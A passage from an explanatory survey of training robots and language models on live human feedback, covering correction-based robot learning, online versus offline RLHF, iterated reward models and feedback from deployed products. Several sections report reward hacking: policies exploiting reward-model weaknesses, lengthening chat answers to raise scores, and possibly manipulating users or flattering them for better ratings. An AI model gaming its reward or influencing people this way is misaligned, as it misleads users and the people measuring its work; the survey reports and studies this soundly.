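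On a physical arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones, and rewards built on them generalized better than rewards a neural network learned directly from the robot's raw state. Non-experts could also teach useful features, but because of the pandemic they did so online with a simulated arm. When they taught every feature from scratch, the advantage over the neural network was less clear.

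Asking for a new feature after every correction the robot can't explain can also go wrong. If a robot learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on it, its feature may stay tied to the vase when somebody moves the laptop. A robot that treats this as a missing feature will keep adding near-duplicates. Lourenço and colleagues use the person's corrections to identify which object an existing feature should follow, then retrain that feature on artificially varied examples. They ask for new data only if no existing feature fits. They tested this on a simulated arm with physical corrections from people.

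### Learning only the difference in rewards

A robot often starts with a policy that does most of the job well. Ordinary IRL would use a person's interventions to estimate their whole reward function, including the parts that the policy already satisfies. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, estimate only the residual reward, which is the difference between what the person wants and the reward the policy was trained on:

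$$r_{\text{person}} = r_{\text{original}} + \theta_R^\top f_R$$

In the MEReQ highway simulation, the original reward penalizes collisions and favors speed. The person also wants the car to stay in the right-hand lane. MEReQ only has to learn the weight for staying in that lane, because the original policy already avoids crashes.

It doesn't even need to know the original reward. The method assumes that the original policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their long-run value, so the policy's probabilities reveal how it ranks them. MEReQ learns a residual value $Q_R$, which reflects the new preference, and combines the two:

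$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha/\hat\alpha}\, e^{Q_R(s,a)/\hat\alpha}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\hat\alpha$ set how random the old and new policies are. Suppose both are 1, and the original policy stays in the middle lane 80% of the time and moves right 20% of the time. If the residual value of moving right is 2 higher than that of staying, the odds of moving right rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the new policy moves right 65% of the time.

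MEReQ learns the residual weights from a person who watches the policy run and takes over whenever they dislike what it does. The update compares the features of the person's actions with those the current policy produces in a simulator, much as Ziebart's does. MEReQ also counts the policy's actions as good enough until shortly before a takeover, which adds training data without extra work for the person. The cycle repeats until the person is in control less than 5% of the time.

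The table shows how many time steps of human control each method needed, on average, to reach that 5% threshold. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate the person's interventions and doesn't infer a reward.

| Task | MEReQ | IRL for the full reward | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway | 654 | 1,270 | 864 |
| Pushing a wine bottle with a real arm | 423 | 564 | 450 |
| Grasping a pillow with a real arm | 149 | 234 | 456 |

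All three methods started from the same policy or an imitation of it. MEReQ needed 25% to 49% fewer human steps than IRL for the full reward, so learning only the difference in reward seems to help. It needed 67% fewer than HG-DAgger for the pillow but only 6% fewer for the bottle, which is well within the margin of error. Each method had three trials, with one operator per task. With simulated experts, MEReQ usually needed the fewest steps, but another imitation method needed fewer for bottle pushing when the threshold was a looser 15%.

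The measure depends on the operator, because someone who gets tired or used to the robot's faults will intervene less, and the policy will appear to have improved. MEReQ also needs a simulator for its updates and a list of the features on which the two rewards might differ. If the operator objects to something not on that list, MEReQ has the same problem as a robot without a feature for height.

### Takeovers without inferred preferences

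In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person takes the controls when the policy is doing badly and hands them back afterwards. Because the policy only imitates the person's actions, it can at best become about as good as that person.

HIL-SERL keeps the takeovers and adds reinforcement learning, so the robot can improve on its teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train it in stages:

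1. An operator moves the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier learns to recognize success from camera images, and its verdict is the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practices while the operator watches, taking over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The policy trains on batches drawn half from the robot's practice and half from human data, which include the takeovers as well as the demonstrations.

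Operators take over less often as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise them to keep each takeover short and specific. If the operator repeatedly finishes the task for the robot, the learner overestimates how good its situation was before the takeover, and training can become unstable.

Their comparison was with imitation learning from the same number of human demonstrations or corrections. A selection of the results:

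| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Plugging in a loose USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

After a few hours of practice on real hardware, average success across all the tasks rose from 49.7% to 100%, and the time per attempt fell from 9.6 seconds to 5.4. But each policy learned only one task in one workspace. The classifier rewards only completion, so the robot doesn't learn what else a person might care about, such as how gently it handles the parts.

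The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to much larger models. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe RECAP, a method for improving a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts that task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct the robot.

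A second network learns from all these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Changes in its predictions show which actions helped. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and then 80 after 10 more steps, the robot has gained 10 steps on the forecast; if it predicts 95 instead, the robot has lost 5. RECAP labels each action's advantage as positive or negative, depending on whether its gain exceeds a threshold for the task, and trains the policy on the actions and their labels. When the robot is used, the policy takes the positive label as input and produces actions to match. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without imitating them.

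RECAP labels every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues doubt that corrections are enough by themselves. They note that taking over disrupts the robot's motion, that experts don't intervene with consistent quality, and that a person can't easily use takeovers to make a robot slightly faster throughout a task. Real operators thus fall short of the expert that the DAgger theorems assume. Because of these limits, RECAP uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot behavior it wouldn't find alone.

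The trials covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the hardest laundry task and the espresso task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. RECAP also clearly outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm using the same robot data, so its success depended on both the feedback and how RECAP used it.

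Newer work mostly tries to learn more from each takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the operator's actions to shape the learner's estimates of which nearby actions are worth taking. The paper compares this approach with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and a third method on five tasks with a real arm, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. Training on each task began with 20 successful demonstrations and continued with live corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes other systems that call for help when the policy is uncertain, or that learn from people how to recover during long tasks. It criticizes this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including parts that a robot could do by other means, and for giving too little attention to changes in the camera images.

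### Separating corrections from practice

These trials show that robots can learn from corrections on real hardware, often within hours. They provide less evidence about whether the corrections had to come during training, because the successful systems usually differed from their baselines in several ways.

| Comparison | What only the better system had |
|---|---|
| Learning from pushes against impedance control | Any learning from the person |
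| MEReQ against HG-DAgger | An inferred reward and practice in a simulator |
| HIL-SERL against imitation | Practice and a success signal |
| RECAP against training on demonstrations | Practice, success labels and corrections |

In the Jenga task, the whip moves too fast for live corrections to be practical, so Luo and colleagues used 30 recorded demonstrations and let the robot practice. Its success rate still reached 100%, compared with 8% for imitation, and the whole improvement came from practice with a success signal. Luo and colleagues nevertheless consider live corrections crucial for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. An earlier version of their system, which used only demonstrations and practice, handled simpler and shorter tasks.

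A direct test would give two robots the same practice time and success signal. One robot's operator would correct it during practice, and the other's would spend the same amount of time recording more demonstrations beforehand. The HIL-SERL comparison instead matched the amount of human data, which leaves out the time operators spend watching. If a demonstration takes ten seconds and resetting the objects takes another ten, an operator could record 270 demonstrations in the hour and a half spent supervising a robot, about ten times as many as the robot started with.

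## Language-model experiments on fixed and refreshed feedback

A language model can write thousands of responses in the time a robot arm takes to attempt one task. This makes it easier for researchers to separate the effects of practice and feedback by letting two policies practice equally and giving only one of them new labels. Many experiments on "online" training instead test only on-policy sampling against a frozen reward model, so their results give no direct evidence about new human judgments. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "online" more strictly, for algorithms that can query the source of preferences during training.

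### New responses, old feedback

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two methods that differed only in where the responses came from. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, both methods minimized

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^2$$

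where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The loss is zero when training has shifted the policy toward the winner and away from the loser by a set amount, which depends on $\beta$. The offline method took its pairs from a stored set of comparisons. In the online method, the current policy wrote the pairs and a preference model picked the winners. That preference model had learned from the same stored comparisons and received no new labels, so the experiment tests on-policy sampling alone.

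A policy can score higher on its training objective by moving further from its starting point. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the responses $y$ that the trained policy $\pi$ generates, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. A value of 3 means, roughly, that the trained policy's typical response is 20 times as likely as it was before training. A separate preference model served as the ground truth for judging the results.

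On four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, the online policies generally did better at the same distance from the starting policy and reached a higher peak. Tuning probably doesn't explain this, because the offline results came from many settings and the online results from one. Both methods still overoptimized, with win rates that rose at first and then fell as the policies moved further away. Sampling new responses made better use of the stored comparisons but did not correct the preference model's mistakes.

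Tang and colleagues found that neither narrow coverage nor the low quality of the stored responses convincingly explained the gap, and that larger policies didn't close it. The offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying which of two responses was preferred, but they generated worse responses. Offline training improved when its data came from a model close to the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training. These findings don't rule out Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging a response is easier than generating one.

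In a later experiment, reported in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses written by a copy of the model. They varied how often they updated the copy. In offline training, it never changed. In online training, it received the trained model's latest weights after every training step, and in "semi-online" training, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested GRPO, an online algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

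A program scored answers to math problems by checking them against the known solution, and a frozen reward model scored responses to ordinary chat requests. The last two columns show results on two tests of chat responses, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
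| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

Online and semi-online training performed similarly, and both clearly beat offline training. The largest exception is the Arena-Hard score for the version refreshed every 10 updates, but with an older GPT-4 as the judge, that version scored 61.1 against 62.8 for online DPO. Samples can therefore be slightly out of date, which lets developers generate many of them in parallel. However, refreshing only every 100 updates made chat training too unstable, though it worked for math.

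The math checker compares each new attempt with a known correct answer, so its scores are accurate. The chat reward model only estimates quality, and the policy raised its scores by writing longer responses. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the version of the policy with the best length-adjusted score. Even with fresh samples, training on chat alone didn't protect math skills, which the chat reward model failed to measure, and accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task instead raised it from 47.4% to 57.3%.

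### Weekly labels from crowdworkers

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, people did judge the current policy. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn the workers saw two responses and picked the more helpful one. The researchers added these choices to the earlier data, trained new preference models and policies, and had the crowdworkers chat with the new policies. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

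They called the process "online", meaning that each round used fresh labels and a new preference model. They noted that this usage was unconventional because they trained a new policy each round instead of continuing to train the old one.

Their reason for going back to people was that preference models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

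- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model;
- 52,000 comparisons of responses that an early preference model had selected, usually as the best of 16;
- 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds.

The final preference model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time on the first part, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the later choices were harder to predict.

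Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policy to one trained without the weekly data. But the final policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies with identical settings, one using the 44,000 original comparisons and the other using 44,000 drawn equally from the three parts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

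This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than an equal number of comparisons of weaker ones. It is weaker evidence that repeated rounds help, because only a third of the mixture came from them. Another third came from the selected responses, which a developer can collect without reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the group's quality improved, so the later labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant. Repeating the experiment with the same people labeling old and new responses in the same week could remove this doubt.

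The weekly rounds also risked narrowing the data, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

### Updating after every 64 choices

More frequent updates are difficult to arrange with people, and recent experiments have mostly used simulated raters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using a reward model as the rater. The rater was built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two responses, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and used that probability to pick a winner at random.

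There were 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, and the rater made one choice for each prompt. The researchers compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the responses compared | Changes to the reward model | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | None after the policy begins to train | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | Trained again from the start after every 25,600 choices | Random |
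| Online | The current policy | Adjusted after every 64 choices | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current policy | Adjusted after every 64 choices | The two of 16 responses whose comparison is most uncertain |

All four procedures train the policy on responses it has just written, so even the offline procedure samples online. The other three also add fresh labels and update the reward model. The experiment therefore tests refreshed feedback more directly than a comparison with ordinary DPO would.

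After each batch of choices, the reward model's parameters $\phi$ move in the direction that makes those choices more probable. The update adds up one term for each choice:

$$\Delta\phi = \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(Y \succ Y')$$

Here $Y$ is the response the rater chose and $Y'$ the one it rejected. The policy then learns from the reward model's predictions. For any pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, its update is

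$$\Delta\theta = \left(p_\phi(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y) - \beta\, \nabla_\theta D(\bar\theta, \theta)$$

The term in brackets is the learning signal for response $Y$. If we ignore $\epsilon$ for now, the signal is positive when the reward model gives $Y$ more than a 50% chance of winning and negative when it gives $Y$ less. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so if one response has an 80% chance of winning, it gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3.

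The second term limits how fast the policy changes. $D$ is the KL divergence between the policy and an "anchor", summed over the words or word fragments of the response. The anchor is a running average of the policy's recent parameters:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\theta$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. A fixed reference policy would hold the learner near its starting point for good. This anchor follows the learner, so the policy can move a long way in small steps.

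Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each signal. With an illustrative value of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the two signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25. Going back to a version from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also helped, but produced worse policies.

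A plausible reason for the benefit is that lowering the probability of a bad response raises the probability of others, including some the policy has never tried. The earlier proofs about DPO described a similar shift. The nudge slightly pushes up the probability of every response in the training pairs, which should reduce how much probability shifts to untried ones.

The information-directed procedure also estimates the reward model's uncertainty. On top of the main network, the model has one output network, or head, for the usual reward estimate and 100 more for measuring uncertainty. Each of the 100 adds together the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained on the rater's choices. The heads should agree where there are many relevant choices, because the trained networks can compensate for the random ones, but where there are few, the random networks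 keep the heads' estimates different. Together these networks add well under 5% to the size of the model.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the chance that one response in a pair beats the other, and the system shows the rater the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Christiano and colleagues used the same ensemble disagreement rule with three networks. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The variance is lowest for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and highest for "positive" against "Neutral".

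With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed policy performed as well as an offline policy trained on 200,000, measured by how often the rater preferred each policy's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The periodic and online procedures also beat the offline one, but by less. By 20,000 choices, the periodic procedure hadn't yet replaced its first policy, so it had gained nothing from fresh labels.

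Fresh labels explain only part of the tenfold saving. The online procedures also use the nudge, and they train the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, while the offline procedure uses random pairs. The information-directed procedure also selects better questions. Asghari and colleagues tried learning from the choices without a reward model too, which beat offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

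They project a 1,000-fold saving once the online learner has seen a million choices, which would take an offline learner a billion to match. This is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates $w$ after $n$ choices, with a separate $a$ and $b$ for each procedure, and following both curves far beyond the data. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. The projection also assumes that a 50-fold increase in online labels, from 20,000 to a million, is worth a 5,000-fold increase in offline ones. If it were worth only a 1,000-fold increase, the saving would be 200-fold.

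The simulated rater probably makes the task easier than it would be with people. It follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes, and its preferences don't change as the policy improves. It also answers at once, whereas the system would have to wait for human raters after every 64 questions. The same rater judges the final policies, so a policy that has learned the rater's errors is still scored as a success. The tenfold reduction in feedback is strong evidence that frequent updates and well-chosen questions can get more out of a stable rater, but it is still unknown whether the reduction would be as large with people.

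### What to carry over between rounds

Developers who collect labels in rounds have to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this choice over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a simulated rater compared the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the comparisons and a policy against that reward model. The rater was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, far larger than the 410-million-parameter policy and the learned reward models, which had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

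This process refreshes the labels and the reward model between rounds but freezes the reward model while the policy trains. In the first round, true scores fell below zero for policies that moved too far from their starting point. In the fourth round, the methods that restarted the policy each time kept positive scores even when the policy moved far from its starting point.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the benefit comes from having more data, since the final reward model is then trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But policies also improved substantially when each reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons and each policy started again from the original model. In that setup, only the source of the responses differed from the first round. This supports the same conclusion as Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized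 datasets.

Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or weights gave little advantage over using the newest model. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores and training against the lowest score from any model both performed nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The starting point for each round's policy mattered even more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, training failed to undo earlier overoptimization, and average true scores stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies improved results steadily but did not repair the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. When a policy writes nearly the same response every time, reinforcement learning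 has few alternatives to reinforce, even if the new reward model is accurate.

Restarting discards whatever the previous policy learned, and Asghari and colleagues never restart their online policy. The two results can both be right. In the iterated experiment, each policy trained for 6,000 steps against a frozen reward model, which is plenty of time to learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the online experiment, new labels arrived after every 64 prompts, so mistakes in the reward model could be corrected before the policy had exploited them for long.

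Pooling should also help with a problem that McKinney and colleagues found in robots, where new agents failed because the reward model had been trained on too little early behavior. The pooled data still cover the early stages that a restarted policy passes through again. But the simulated rater applied the same standard in every round. If people's standards change, old labels may conflict with new ones, and the best mixture could contain fewer old labels.

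Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The number of useful rounds may well differ for larger models. A developer could decide when to stop by checking whether people still disagree with the reward model about the newest responses.

### Written corrections to a cheap grader

An expert can explain what is wrong with a response as well as choose between two. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a cheap model grades the policy's responses during training, and an expert corrects the grader from time to time. The "expert" is a stronger language model that writes a detailed judgment and a score. Besides having Claude Haiku 4.5 plan alignment experiments, the study has a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write short stories. The training cycle is as follows:

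1. The policy trains against the cheap grader.
2. After a fixed number of steps, or once the expert's scores begin to fall, training pauses.
3. The expert judges a sample of the policy's latest responses in writing.
4. The grader learns from these judgments, and the policy continues from where it was.

All three meanings of "online" apply, except that the fresh judgments come from a model. The study measures how much of the possible improvement each method achieves, from 0% for the policy before training to 100% for a policy trained with an expert score for every response. Training the latter policy takes on the order of 100,000 judgments.

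| Method | Stories: improvement achieved | Stories: saving in expert judgments | Plans: improvement achieved | Plans: saving in expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 8% | | 39% | |
| Corrections in the grader's prompt | Up to 35% | 50-fold | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Grader fine-tuned on the judgments | About 80% | Up to 20-fold | | |
| Grader fine-tuned on more judgments | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | 10-fold |

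Corrections in the prompt, given as a scoring guide or a few worked examples, helped little after the first round. For the plans, they were no better than leaving the grader uncorrected. Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's weights, worked much better.

The form of the feedback mattered as much as its timing. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round, even with as many judgments as the version that used the most. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy soon found new weaknesses. A grader that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores. Unlike a score of 60, a comment can name what was wrong with a story, and the grader can then check other stories for the same flaw.

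In the tests with prompts, the researchers tried sending the expert the responses on which the grader's own scores varied most, and those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert. Neither method did better than random selection. Asghari and colleagues' success with uncertainty may therefore depend on having thousands of choices to learn from, whereas a prompt holds only 5 to 10 judgments.

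This study also found overoptimization hard to reverse. The prompt-based methods used most of their expert judgments to check for it and to choose between candidate prompts for the grader. The study measured its savings against expert grading of every response, so they show how much expert time a corrected grader can replace. They are weaker evidence on whether the corrections have to come during training, because the study had no grader that received the same number of judgments at the start and none later. It also ran each method only once or twice, and it used a model in place of human experts, who might be less consistent.

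### Updates without new human labels

Some systems update the reward model during training without new human labels. Whether this can correct mistakes depends on what the system uses to judge the new responses.

Researchers can sometimes use old human feedback to judge new behavior accurately. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. They found that even in leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. Rewarding only the correct choice would reinforce those critiques, so they also reward the model for making the same main points as a person who reviewed the same pair earlier.

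Few datasets contain such reviews, so a helper model learns to predict this reward and supplies it for pairs that nobody has reviewed. The helper's training is "online" because it continues as the reward model's critiques change. No person reads the new critiques. The old human review is still a valid standard for them because they concern the same two responses, but it can't be used this way for responses the reviewer never saw.

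R2M and SAVE evaluate entirely new responses, and both start from the reward model's own scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. R2M then trains the reward model on a pair of these, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes the text.

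SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds a part to the reward model that predicts the mean score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. It labels responses well above the predicted mean as good and those well below it as bad, and ignores those near it, especially early in training. It then trains the reward model to separate the good and bad responses further.

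In the earlier example with three answers, the danger is that the reward model was not trained on any comparisons with C and overrates it. Suppose the policy writes each answer once.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score | Label under R2M's pairing rule | Label under SAVE, with a predicted mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | None | None, as it equals the mean |
| B | 0 | 0 | Loser | Bad |
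| C | −1 | 2 | Winner | Good |

Both rules train the reward model to rank C above B, although people would prefer B 73% of the time. The policy produces the response that exposes this error, but the label comes from the same reward model, so the update reinforces the error.

R2M can escape this only if the hidden states contain information that changes the scores. They seem to, since the reward model's accuracy on a test set of preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, depending on the policy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.4% with a frozen reward model, 34.5% with R2M, and 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states. During its original training on large amounts of text, a policy could well have learned information about good writing that the reward model lacks.

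Self-labeling was unreliable without the hidden states. A simpler version that only retrained the reward model's final layer on its own rankings raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 31.0% but cut the win rate on a summarization task from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M raised the summarization win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute the simpler version's limits mainly to its use of labels from the reward model's own scores.

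Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, without using hidden states, left a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks almost unchanged, at 76.0% to 76.1%. This rule forces the two scores apart even when the responses are equally good, so the reward model may learn to favor a superficial difference between them. SAVE raised the average from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% for further training on stored preferences. SAVE reached only 76.5% when the policy stayed frozen, which suggests that responses from an improving policy are more useful for training the reward model.

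A new policy trained with SAVE's improved reward model won 54.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 51.7% with the original reward model. Unlike the new agents in the Atari experiment, it benefited from a reward model that had developed alongside another policy. But language models, not people, judged the responses.

Self-labeling can strengthen distinctions that a reward model already makes correctly but too weakly, and may help it apply them to new kinds of responses. Hidden states or another model can also add information the reward model lacked. These methods cannot be relied on to correct a mistake that all of these sources share, and they do not show when people's preferences have changed. If users come to prefer shorter answers, a reward model that favors long ones will keep rating long answers higher until it is trained on new human judgments or on data about how people use the product.

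## Evidence from deployed systems that learn from their users

People who use a product respond to it without being asked, by accepting a suggestion, rephrasing a question or pressing a thumbs-down button. The developer can train on these responses without paying anyone for them. The supply is large. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts what a programmer will do next, handles over 400 million requests a day. The responses are also current, because they concern the version of the product now running.

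Users' messages are harder to interpret than a paid rater's answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed approval. Another 26.5% asked again with a correction or some other hint about what was wrong, and 4.8% just repeated the request. The rest opened a conversation or moved on to something new. Moving on could mean that the last answer was good or that the user had given up on it.

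Users also decide whether to give feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt a chatbot was flattering them and began using it only for practical tasks. If many people do this, ratings of its conversation will come mostly from those who like the flattery.

Users also usually reveal their opinions, worries and plans to the policy before rating its answer. Paid raters who compare two finished responses reveal much less, although Anthropic's crowdworkers did chat with the models they judged. A policy can use what a rater reveals to earn a better rating by influencing the person instead of doing the task well.

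### Button presses in a cooperative game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent on live feedback in CerealBar, a game in which two players collect matching sets of cards. A person typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out, and could press a button at any time to rate its behavior as good or bad.

A fixed rule turned the presses into rewards, with no reward model. The rule allowed 0.2 seconds for reaction time, added up the presses between one action and the next, and gave the action +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. An action without any presses took the reward of the next action within eight steps that had one. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong both before and after this step.

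The agent first learned from recordings of 456 games between two people. It then played a round of games with users, trained on all the data so far, and played the next round. For an action $a$ with reward $r$, the update was

$$\Delta\theta = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}\right) r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $s$ includes the instruction and what the agent could see. Deep COACH used the same ratio, but here the limit of 1 keeps old praise from gaining weight as the policy changes.

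Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Crowdworkers judged correctness afterwards from recordings, so the agent couldn't raise its score just by pleasing the person it was playing with. But users might also have learned to give easier instructions. To test this, Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last agents side by side without telling users which was which. In that comparison, the first agent got 70.4% right and the last got 83.6%, so users' adaptation accounted for about a fifth of the improvement.

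A second experiment compared the button presses with demonstrations. Two agents started from the same recordings, then one learned from users' feedback and the other from an equal number of new games between two people. They performed about equally well over the three rounds for which there were enough demonstrations. Feedback on the agent's own behavior therefore wasn't clearly more informative per game than demonstrations, but it took less human labor because nobody had to play the agent's part. Another agent started with about a quarter of the recordings and improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but only 2% of its first users' games with it got a positive rating.

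These users were crowdworkers who knew their feedback would train the agent and needed it to do well. People using a commercial product have less reason to teach it carefully. The 11 rounds cost almost $16,000.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor's programmers give feedback simply by working. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how Tab learns when to suggest an edit and when to show nothing. A simplified version of their fixed rule gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

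$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real rule also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. There is no separate reward model. The training algorithm needs responses to the current policy's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

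The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01. Programmers benefited because unwanted suggestions interrupted them less often.

Designers also choose what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, which treats a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion, the system records a rejection, so the policy may learn to prefer short suggestions.

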